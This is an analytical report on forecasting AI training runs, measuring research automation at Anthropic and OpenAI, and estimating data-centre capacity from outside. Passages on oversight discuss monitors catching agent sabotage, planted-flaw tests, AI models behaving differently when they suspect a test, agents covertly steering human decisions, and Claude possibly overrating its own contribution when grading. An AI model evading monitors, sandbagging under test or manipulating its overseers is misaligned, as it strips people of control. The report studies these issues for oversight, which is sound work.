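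Meta's best checks came near the end, when it extended the amount of text the model could handle at once from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages. At each stage, it continued training until the model's results on short texts had recovered completely and the model could find a planted fact in a long text without error. Someone watching the run could tell whether the model had met these conditions, which most plans for post-training don't allow.

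### From loss to test scores

Customers and regulators care about what a model can do, which may change much more abruptly than its loss. Steady improvement on individual steps can produce a sharp rise in the number of tasks completed. If a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets 90 per cent of steps right will finish about 12 per cent of such tasks. At 95 per cent it will finish 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it will finish 82 per cent.

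OpenAI tried to predict such results for GPT-4 using HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training had finished. It based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI published the graph for one group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

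A more important limitation than this miss is that the method works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve, because developers can't fit a trend to scores that are all zero. The abilities that most interest a safety team may be ones that no small model has.

Meta used two steps to forecast Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science:

1. It fitted a line relating training compute to the log-probability that its small models gave to the correct answers.
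2. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating that log-probability to the share of questions that models got right. For this step, it added the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute.

Putting the planned compute through both steps gave a forecast of the score before the large run began. The forecast was only slightly too low, which is impressive given that the largest of the small runs had used about 1/3,800 of that compute. But the score on ARC Challenge was easy to forecast. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3 per cent, and the finished Llama 3 scored 96.9 per cent. Even a fairly large error in the first step barely changes a score so close to the top of an S-shaped curve. An accurate forecast on a test where the model scored 50 per cent would have been much better evidence.

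Later research disagrees about how reliable such methods are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found that scores closely followed the expected simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts scores directly from the pre-training budget, without first predicting the loss, and reports predictable trends on several popular tests.

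Both could be right. Cutting out the middle step removes one source of error, and popular tests may be unusually predictable. The step from loss to score is also a known weak point, which *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) discusses in its review of earlier work. A multiple-choice score counts only the answer the model ranks first. If the probability of the right answer rises from 20 to 30 per cent while a wrong answer stays at 35, the model has improved but its score hasn't changed. The score then jumps when the right answer passes 35 per cent.

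*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the histories of openly available models. The network predicts a new model's later scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for the usual S-shaped curve. That would be accurate enough for most planning. But the average may hide large errors, since performance on some tasks levels off or gets worse as models grow, and accuracy on open models doesn't prove that the method works on the largest private ones.

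The wording of the target matters too. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted a formula much like the one for loss to the chance of solving a problem within a given number of attempts. The exponent that corresponds to b rose from about 0.12 to 0.38 as the number of attempts increased. A hundredfold increase in compute would leave 57 per cent of the reducible gap with the lower exponent and 18 per cent with the higher one. If a plan promises a test score without fixing the number of attempts, the developer has a lot of freedom in how to meet it.

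All of this concerns models before most of their post-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how high a model can score after post-training, given its pre-training compute. They collected results for about 5,000 existing model versions and tested more than 2,000 others. For each of six tests, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models should fall below at a given amount of compute, then checked their estimates against models released in the following months. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on hard mathematics.

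On four of the tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98 per cent. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above it. These results suggest that pre-training compute still limits what post-training can achieve in many areas. However, Zhang and colleagues made these checks only at levels of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so they did not test whether the pattern extends to a larger run, which is what a frontier developer usually needs to know. The curves' average error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so including compute improved the predictions less than one might expect.

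### On-target loss, disappointing model

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. The loss may still fall if a model gets slightly better at predicting common phrases but slightly worse at predicting the one line on which a proof depends. Two models trained with the same compute can also be good at different things because, as *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out, different training data lead to different test results. A developer that hopes to sell to programmers could hit its loss target with a model trained on too little code for their needs.

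Improvements found in experiments on small models can also disappear at full size. Meta tried finishing the pre-training of its 8-billion-parameter model on the practice questions from two mathematics tests. This improved the model's results by 24 per cent on one test and 6.4 per cent on the other. The gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible, apparently because it could already reason well without the practice. Adding the small model's 24 per cent to the large model's forecast would have set a target that the run could not meet, however good its loss.

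Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed in 2024 with the models from their latest large pre-training runs, though he notes that others disputed a general slowdown. Because the companies keep their forecasts private, outsiders can't tell whether those runs missed their expected loss or reached it and still produced models that weren't worth the money. In the first case the developer should look for a fault in the run, and in the second it should question how it chose its target.

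GPT-4 is a milder but better documented example. Its loss matched the forecast, but it did worse than forecast on the easiest programming problems. An accurate forecast of loss therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of capabilities for the same run.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers usually track the share of problems that the model solves. That share can't pass 100 per cent, and in practice it levels off sooner. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

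R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R(C) is the share solved after compute C, R₀ is the starting share and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

A model that starts at 20 per cent, with a ceiling of 60 per cent, a C_mid of 10,000 chip-hours and a B of 2, reaches 40 per cent after 10,000 chip-hours, 52 per cent after 20,000, 57.6 per cent after 40,000 and 59.4 per cent after 80,000. The first of these doublings adds 12 points and the last adds less than two, so a manager needs to know where on the curve the run is.

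To test the method, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its progress on 1,000 problems set aside from the same collection. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the rest of the run followed it closely. A larger model also followed a forecast fitted at 16,000 chip-hours and extended to 45,000. When they repeated a shorter run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about two percentage points either way. That margin is slightly larger than the expected gain from the last doubling in the example above.

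The ceiling depended heavily on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent. Training on small batches of problems looked better at first and then fell behind. In these small-batch runs, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while scores on the set-aside problems kept rising, so a developer that tracked only the set-aside scores would have seen nothing wrong. The forecasts also depend on a stable run, and some of the methods that Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 4,000 chip-hours.

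*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a separate group, tested this kind of forecast on a wider range of tasks. The researchers trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics plus some programming. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of each run, the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, on which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They then continued each run to step 350, by which point it had used nearly twice as much compute as in the first 200 steps.

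The forecasts held up well for mathematics and for the average of all the tests, but were much less reliable for programming and planning. The straight line and the S-shaped curve were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. A manager deciding at step 200 whether to pay for more training would have had two conflicting forecasts that both fit the data very well. Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why both fit so well, which is that both curves approximate the same underlying process over a limited range. This gives no reason to trust either curve far beyond the data.

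They also found that training often increased the number of problems the model solved at the first attempt but reduced the number it solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model rely more on its most common approaches and less on rare ones that some problems needed. On a planning task that the original model almost always failed, however, success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent. In subjects outside the training, the same mathematics training often moved two models' performance in opposite directions. A developer should therefore track results in several subjects and at more than one number of attempts before concluding that a run is going well.

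### Do the forecasts still help?

Caputo argues that laws on frontier AI were designed for a period when compute roughly predicted capability. Regulators could count a developer's chips, estimate how good its next model would be and prepare. If progress comes from reasoning methods and reinforcement learning instead, a threshold based on pre-training compute may miss the models that matter, and regulators will have much less warning.

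His suggestion in early 2025 that pre-training was hitting a wall now looks too strong. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP later that year, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that pre-training compute is still informative about the finished product. But his concern about predictability has held up. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs ten thousand times smaller, while published forecasts for reinforcement learning extrapolate only two or three times beyond their data.

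A pre-training forecast comes from other, smaller models, so it exists before the large run begins. Khatri and colleagues instead used the first part of a run to predict the rest of it. They could compare training methods on a small model using little compute, but they could not use its performance ceiling to predict a larger model's, which was much higher. They left finding a law that covers different model sizes to future work, and Cheng and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that begin this work.

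A forecast made halfway through a training run is still useful to managers, because they can stop the run and save the other half of the compute. But reaching the halfway point is taking more compute. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model as for pre-training, so half of that stage took less than 2 per cent. They also report that OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between two successive models. If a developer starting from DeepSeek's ratio increased its reinforcement learning compute tenfold, it would use the equivalent of nearly a fifth of its pre-training compute before the halfway point.

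Unpredictable gains from reinforcement learning are a bigger problem for regulators than for developers. Under the proposals for disclosure before training, a developer could give a government the model's expected loss and perhaps a range of test scores, but it would have little basis for predicting those gains. By the time the developer can make a forecast halfway through training, the model may already have the ability that the government wanted to hear about.

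METR's template for safety policies provides a partial answer. Under it, developers use scaling laws to estimate how much compute would take a model past a danger threshold, and repeat their full evaluations whenever *effective compute*, which also counts improvements in method, has grown fourfold. The template also requires new evaluations at least every six months, to catch gains from post-training. A fixed date works even when the forecast is wrong, though six months is a long time at the current pace. Regulators could add a requirement that would take little work to meet. Halfway through each large reinforcement learning run, the developer would file its forecast, including scores on subjects outside the training data, and later report the result beside it.

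## How can a firm measure the progress of its research as a whole?

A developer can't tell from a forecast for one training run whether its research is getting faster or slower. Most research compute goes to experiments, which may help several later models or none, and a run can hit its target using ideas the team had two years earlier. AI *agents*, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the research. Managers therefore need to know whether the agents are speeding up the research and whether people still understand it.

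Four kinds of measure are easy to confuse. *Inputs* are what the programme consumes, mainly staff and compute. *Activity* is what people and agents do with them, such as writing code or running experiments. *Outputs* are better results, such as a method that trains an equally good model with less compute. *Oversight* is how well people understand and control the work. Suppose a developer doubles its chips and runs three times as many experiments, but next year's model needs as much compute as this year's to reach the same score. Inputs and activity have grown, but the research hasn't made training more efficient.

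### Fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for research automation and its effects. The table groups them by what they mainly measure. The effort column is based on the paper's feasibility ratings. The last column combines the paper's recommendations with its judgement of how sensitive each figure is.

| Mainly measures | Metric | Effort to collect | Suitable recipient |
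|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Low to moderate | Managers; outsiders can estimate headcount |
| Inputs | Compute by use, such as training, experiments and internal agents | Low to moderate | Government, in confidence |
| Inputs | Compute as a share of research spending | Low | Government, in confidence |
| Capability | AI results on tests of research tasks | Low | Public |
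| Capability | Trials comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams | Moderate | Public |
| Activity | Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Low | Public |
| Activity | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Managers; public in summary |
| Outputs | Fall in the compute needed for a given score | Low to moderate | Public, ideally as an industry figure |
| Oversight | AI's part in major decisions | Moderate to high | Government, in confidence |
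| Oversight | Share of deliberate sabotage that monitoring catches in tests | Moderate to high | Public in summary; auditors in detail |
| Oversight | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Low | Public |
| Oversight | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of human review | Moderate to high | Auditors |
| Oversight | Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Moderate to high | Government, in confidence |
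| Oversight | Actions that AI systems may take without approval | Low to moderate | Auditors; public in summary |

Several of these metrics can help track progress, but only the fall in compute needed to reach a given score measures research output directly. If a score that took 10²⁵ FLOP last year takes 4 × 10²⁴ this year, the developer needs 60 per cent less compute for it. However, estimating this fall well may require training models that nobody will use, and it doesn't show whether the best possible score has improved.

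The result can also depend on model size. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A developer could therefore report a jump in efficiency by moving to larger runs, even if it invented nothing that year.

The input metrics are easy to collect because finance and personnel departments already hold most of the data, but they are ambiguous. A developer that spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else has a compute share of 75 per cent. If chip rents rise by half, the share rises to 82 per cent, although the agents are doing no more of the work. Headcount is also ambiguous, because it should eventually fall if agents replace researchers but may rise until then, as each researcher is more valuable with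 agents to direct.

The paper's best suggestion is to compare teams, which several of the metrics allow. A company-wide average would hide differences between them. Safety research, for example, may be harder to automate than capabilities research because success is harder to measure. If a survey found that agents had doubled the speed of the pre-training team but sped up the safety team by only a fifth, the company would have a reason to move staff or compute.

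Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the metrics lag behind automation, so managers may have little time to respond to a worrying trend. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and might understate automation for fear of regulation.

### Anthropic's automation index

The most ambitious published measure of research automation is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale that Epoch AI developed:

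| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, with no AI involvement |
| AL1–AL2 | People, with lesser degrees of AI help |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI does everything, with no person involved |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would have to find a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

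According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records for July 2026, including Slack messages. It arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much of it AI did, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level of AI involvement.

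By this measure, Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

An increase is believable, but its size depends partly on where the scale's thresholds fall. Suppose that by February Claude was already doing most of the work on many tasks but still needed slightly too much direction to count as leading them. A modest improvement could then have moved all of those tasks past the threshold at once.

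The result also depends on which tasks are listed. A list drawn from July's records will tend to miss work that agents had already made unnecessary and include work that exists only because of agents, such as reading their logs. Readers need to know how Anthropic weights the categories as well. If Claude leads 100 small categories that together take up 10 per cent of staff time, it leads 26 per cent of the 378 categories but only 10 per cent of the work measured by time.

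The greatest weakness is that Anthropic's own models did both the investigating and the grading. Claude could overrate its own contribution or misjudge work that left little written record. A separate grader helps only if the two systems make different mistakes. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

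Outside engineers could check Claude's grades with fairly little work by rating a random sample of 400 tasks without seeing those grades. If they also found that Claude led about 26 per cent of the tasks, the sampling error would be about four percentage points either way. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with internal access, monitor metrics of this kind. This check would be a good first job for them.

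### OpenAI's agent workdays

OpenAI counts *agent workdays*, each equal to eight hours of running time by one agent. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the researchers worked.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* works out that 3.1 agent workdays is 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, and points out that this isn't the same as three days of human research. An agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed experiment adds one workday to the total.

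On 18 November, OpenAI published a second set of measurements, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher now ran 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. But Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report for the safety research organisation Apollo Research, give the figure as 5.7 agent workdays per human workday. If Infobae is right and researchers work five days a week, the ratio per human workday is about 8 (5.7 × 7 ÷ 5). The ratio has therefore grown 1.8-fold since August if the 5.7 is per human workday, or 2.6-fold if it is per calendar day.

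Spending on agents has a similar problem. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. OpenAI calculates this at the prices it charges customers, so the figure isn't what the agents cost the company. It would also rise if researchers switched to a more expensive model for the same work.

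The November post divides its measurements into inputs, process and outputs, and puts lines of code and experiments under outputs. Both fit better under activity, because a team can write more code and run more experiments without learning anything new. In September, OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but noted that its available compute had also grown significantly. It cautioned that the pace of progress probably wouldn't increase as much as such measures.

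Success on tasks that researchers assign is more informative. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models.

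Part of the rise could come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79 per cent on monitoring tasks and 25 per cent on serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the assigned work to four-tenths, the overall success rate rises from about 30 to 47 per cent, even though the agents haven't improved.

A changing mix of tasks can also hide real improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder work. In September, the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's data on real research tasks as flat. The later figures weaken that reading but don't refute it, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the increase came from the mix. OpenAI could settle the question by giving each new model the same set of past assignments.

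In one of two surveys also included in the November post, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. That choice closely resembles a threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. Chan and colleagues quote the policy as rating a model "High" for self-improvement if its impact equals that of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The survey suggests that the latest model may have reached that level, though it measured researchers' preferences rather than their output.

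*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the other survey, in which OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its compute. Nobody had to make the trade, so these answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of productivity.

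OpenAI also asked researchers to say who came up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Post-training and safety researchers still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts rely on memory, but they provide evidence about where ideas come from, which a count of agent hours cannot provide.

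### A sustained twofold acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a criterion for when automation has changed the pace of research. Chan and colleagues quote it as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This doubling of pace must be sustained and caused by AI. Anthropic concluded in September that it hadn't met the criterion. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it said in a November amendment to its share prospectus that it may do so soon.

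How much a firm's progress appears to have sped up depends heavily on the baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines results from many tests, and finds that the best score began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Epoch AI has since put the rate at 14 points a year from late 2024, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 7.4. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17 per cent faster than the 14-point rate and more than twice as fast as the earlier one.

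The criterion also has to include the cause of an acceleration, because the rate of progress can almost double without AI leading the work. This happened in 2024, nearly two years before Claude led even 1 per cent of Anthropic's research. Epoch AI notes that the 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

To isolate the effect of AI on its research, a developer has to estimate how fast the research would have progressed without AI. Suppose a progress index was rising by 8 points a year and now rises by 16, but extra compute alone would have raised the rate to 12. The rate of progress has doubled, but AI has increased it by only a third, from 12 to 16. Trials in which some teams work without agents for a few weeks would improve the estimate, though teams would resist them if agents are as valuable as OpenAI's survey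 suggests.

Researchers also disagree about how much the whole programme speeds up when individuals work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this, and its author guessed that a fivefold acceleration of researchers' work would be enough.

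A simple formula known as Amdahl's law helps to explain how the estimates can be so far apart:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the programme's time that depends on researchers' work, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. The rest of the time goes to things that faster work by researchers can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish. Doubling the overall pace takes a fivefold acceleration of researchers' work if p is 62.5 per cent, but about a 40-fold acceleration if p is 51.3 per cent. The whole gap could therefore come from disagreement about whether researchers' work takes up slightly more than half the time or closer to two-thirds. Redwood Research's estimate seems at least as plausible as Anthropic's, but neither is precise enough to support a promise to act when progress doubles.

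The same formula shows why an automation index can be a poor guide to speed. If agents do their share of the work almost instantly, nearly all the time that remains is spent on human work. Cutting that work from 20 to 10 per cent of the original time raises the speed-up from 5-fold to 10-fold, and cutting it to 5 per cent raises the speed-up to 20-fold. The automated share rises only from 80 to 90 and then 95 per cent, so a smaller rise in the index could come with a larger gain in speed.

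By the earlier test for plans, Anthropic's criterion has a clear quantity but lacks a method and an outside judge. METR's independent assessment in November found that Anthropic, with help from internal AI, was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that baseline differs from the one in Anthropic's criterion. Before it declares a result, Anthropic should specify the index, the period over which progress has to double, and how it will separate the effect of AI from that of extra compute.

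### Review, direction and authorisation

Pistillo and colleagues argue that the usual activity measures have already reached their limits or soon will. By November, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's merged code, so the share can rise by less than ten points, even if the research becomes ten times faster.

The number of agent workdays has no upper limit, but a single project can distort it. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. If they all ran throughout, that was 110,000 agent workdays. In an organisation of 1,000 researchers, this project alone would raise that week's ratio of agent to human workdays by 22, and almost none of that increase would reflect how the organisation ordinarily does research.

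Apollo Research would instead measure what people have stopped doing themselves. For *review*, it proposes planting flaws in agents' work, such as a hidden security hole in some code, and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. If the monitors miss 50 of 1,000 planted flaws and the reviewers find 10 of those, 40 get through and the miss rate is 4 per cent. Airport security in the United States already uses a similar test, which adds images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays.

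A test like this would help interpret the figures developers already publish. Anthropic's online monitor blocked about one in every 47,000 agent decisions in August. The rate could be low because the agents rarely do anything dangerous or because the monitor rarely detects it when they do, and planting flaws could show which. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers who work behind the monitors. They also warn that the results would probably be too favourable, because reviewers and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test.

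They would also measure the time from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Most of the delay came after the review began, and a faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes.

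Human review could also run out of capacity. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people examine about 50 of them. At that pace, an incident that produced 5,000 urgent flags would take 100 weeks to clear. Reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency, but how much faster is unknown. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that those 50 transcripts are about 0.0001 per cent or less of agent activity. That figure counts only dedicated safety review of the most serious flags, and researchers also see what agents do during their own work.

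For *direction*, Apollo Research would have developers report the automation level of each type of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. An average across all tasks can hide such a line. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. If AI leads two or three tasks in every line, people are involved throughout. If it leads all the tasks in two lines and six elsewhere, those two lines could run from start to finish with people doing little more than supervising. Developers would also report how much compute agents can use on experiments without asking for approval, since agents can't make much progress on an idea without compute.

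For *authorisation*, developers would list the decisions that only people may make, such as starting a large training run or weakening the monitoring of agents, and disclose any case in which an agent made one. They would also plant flawed proposals and count how many the responsible person rejects. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, when the agent had secretly been told to favour it. A company could therefore require a human signature on every major decision and still have agents determine most of the results.

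These measures come closer than agent hours to showing who controls the research, although the report sometimes reads too much into existing figures. Its summary cites Claude leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's work as evidence that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. But AL4 describes how a task gets done, and the report later finds that people still make the consequential decisions. Listing the reserved decisions would take far less work than running the tests with planted flaws. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions, but according to Pistillo and colleagues it hasn't yet named them.

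## What can outsiders observe without the firm's help?

Outsiders can easily spot a data centre that uses as much power as a city. Physical signs of a data centre can appear years before its capacity is in use, and they give a fair idea of a programme's size and timetable. They reveal much less about what the developer does with its chips, and outsiders can't see how its researchers and agents spend their time. Tests of released models help show how the chips were used, but the results come late.

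### Early and late signals

| Signal | What an outsider can infer | Lead time | Main error | How easily a firm can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power permits | Location, planned power, sometimes the owner and layout | One to four years before the site runs | Plans change | Hard where governments publish permits |
| Satellite images | Stage of construction, cooling capacity | A few months to about three years | A finished building may stand idle | Hard for large sites, easier for small ones |
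| Chip orders and imports | How much compute a firm or country could install | Three months or more | The buyer may not be the user | Moderately hard, because few firms make the chips |
| Hiring | Which sites or skills are growing | Months, very roughly | An advert may not lead to a hire | Easy |
| Model releases | The best model the firm is willing to sell | None | A better model may exist inside | Easy to delay |
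| Prices | Whether serving has become cheaper or capacity scarce | None | A price cut may be a bid for customers | The price is public, the reason private |
| Test results | What released models can do | None | The test may be too easy | Easy for unreleased models |

For the first four signals, the lead time is the time until the new capacity starts operating. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that large sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, and permits usually come before construction. Hiring and prices are the weakest signals, because so many ordinary business decisions affect them.

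### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate computing power from a photograph of a roof. They first find sites through news, company announcements, other databases and satellite images. The combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes large AI data centres from warehouses.

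The researchers then look for documents. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Generator capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak power, but it is becoming less reliable at the largest sites, where the generators sometimes cover much less than the full load.

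The main estimate comes from the cooling, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

*IT power* is the power used by the computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. If a building has 60 cooling units that can each remove 2 MW of heat, and its total cooling capacity is 1.2 times its IT power, then its IT power is 100 MW. At a PUE of 1.4, the site needs 140 MW in total. If each chip uses 1 kW, or 1.74 kW including its share of the other computing equipment, the building can hold about 57,000 chips.

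Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. For Google's Omaha site, its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. However, the researchers tuned the model on some of the same reference data they use to report its accuracy, so it may do worse on unfamiliar designs. They once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another, but they rejected the figure as unrealistic for a building of that size.

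Converting power to compute adds a further error. Epoch AI often infers the type of chip from what the owner has recently acquired, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. The type matters a great deal, as its pages on *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger* show. They measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak speed:

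| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |

An analyst who estimated the compute at Huawei's site from its power, assuming it was as efficient as Abilene, would overstate it 2.6-fold. Tracking only power can also understate growth in compute. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, but the record for compute has doubled every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

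Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that images can't show indoor hardware but defends them as a way to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. That seems right. Cooling equipment shows the most a site could run, but not whether it is running at that level.

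### Stargate in Abilene, date by date

Abilene is the most advanced site of Stargate, the data-centre programme that serves OpenAI. Crusoe builds the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. On 18 March 2025, Crusoe (2025) published a usable baseline. It expected to energise the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and complete six more in mid-2026, for a total of 1.2 GW. The following table sets the companies' statements beside Epoch AI's timeline, which gives IT power:

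| Date | What companies or filings stated | What Epoch AI observed or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | | Workers begin clearing land |
| 28 June 2025 | Oracle had begun delivering racks of chips | Building 1 nearly finished |
| Late September 2025 | First phase "live" | Building 1 running (103 MW); Building 2 unfinished |
| 24 December 2025 | Planned completion of four data halls | Building 2 running (206 MW) |
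| 24 March 2026 | Building 4 due by now | Buildings 3 and 4 look complete, but few cars are parked outside |
| 22 April 2026 | 200 MW running | Still only two buildings running |
| 23 May 2026 | | Buildings 3 and 4 probably running (412 MW) |
| 28 July 2026 | | Buildings 5 to 8 roofed but not confirmed as running |
| 10 September 2026 | Six buildings delivered | Six buildings running (618 MW) |
| 1 November 2026 | | All eight probably running (824 MW) |

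Whether the site was late depends on what Crusoe meant by "completed". If Crusoe meant the buildings would be standing, the second phase was roughly on time. If it meant the chips would be running, two of the six buildings were on time, two were at most about ten weeks late, and the last two were probably more than four months late. The target for the first phase is just as ambiguous, because a builder can energise a site before anyone installs the chips.

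Outsiders can also misjudge progress by comparing power figures that measure different things. Crusoe's 1.2 GW is total power, whereas the 200 MW that Oracle reported in April was IT power. Dividing the second by the first would give a sixth as the share of capacity running, but the actual share was a quarter.

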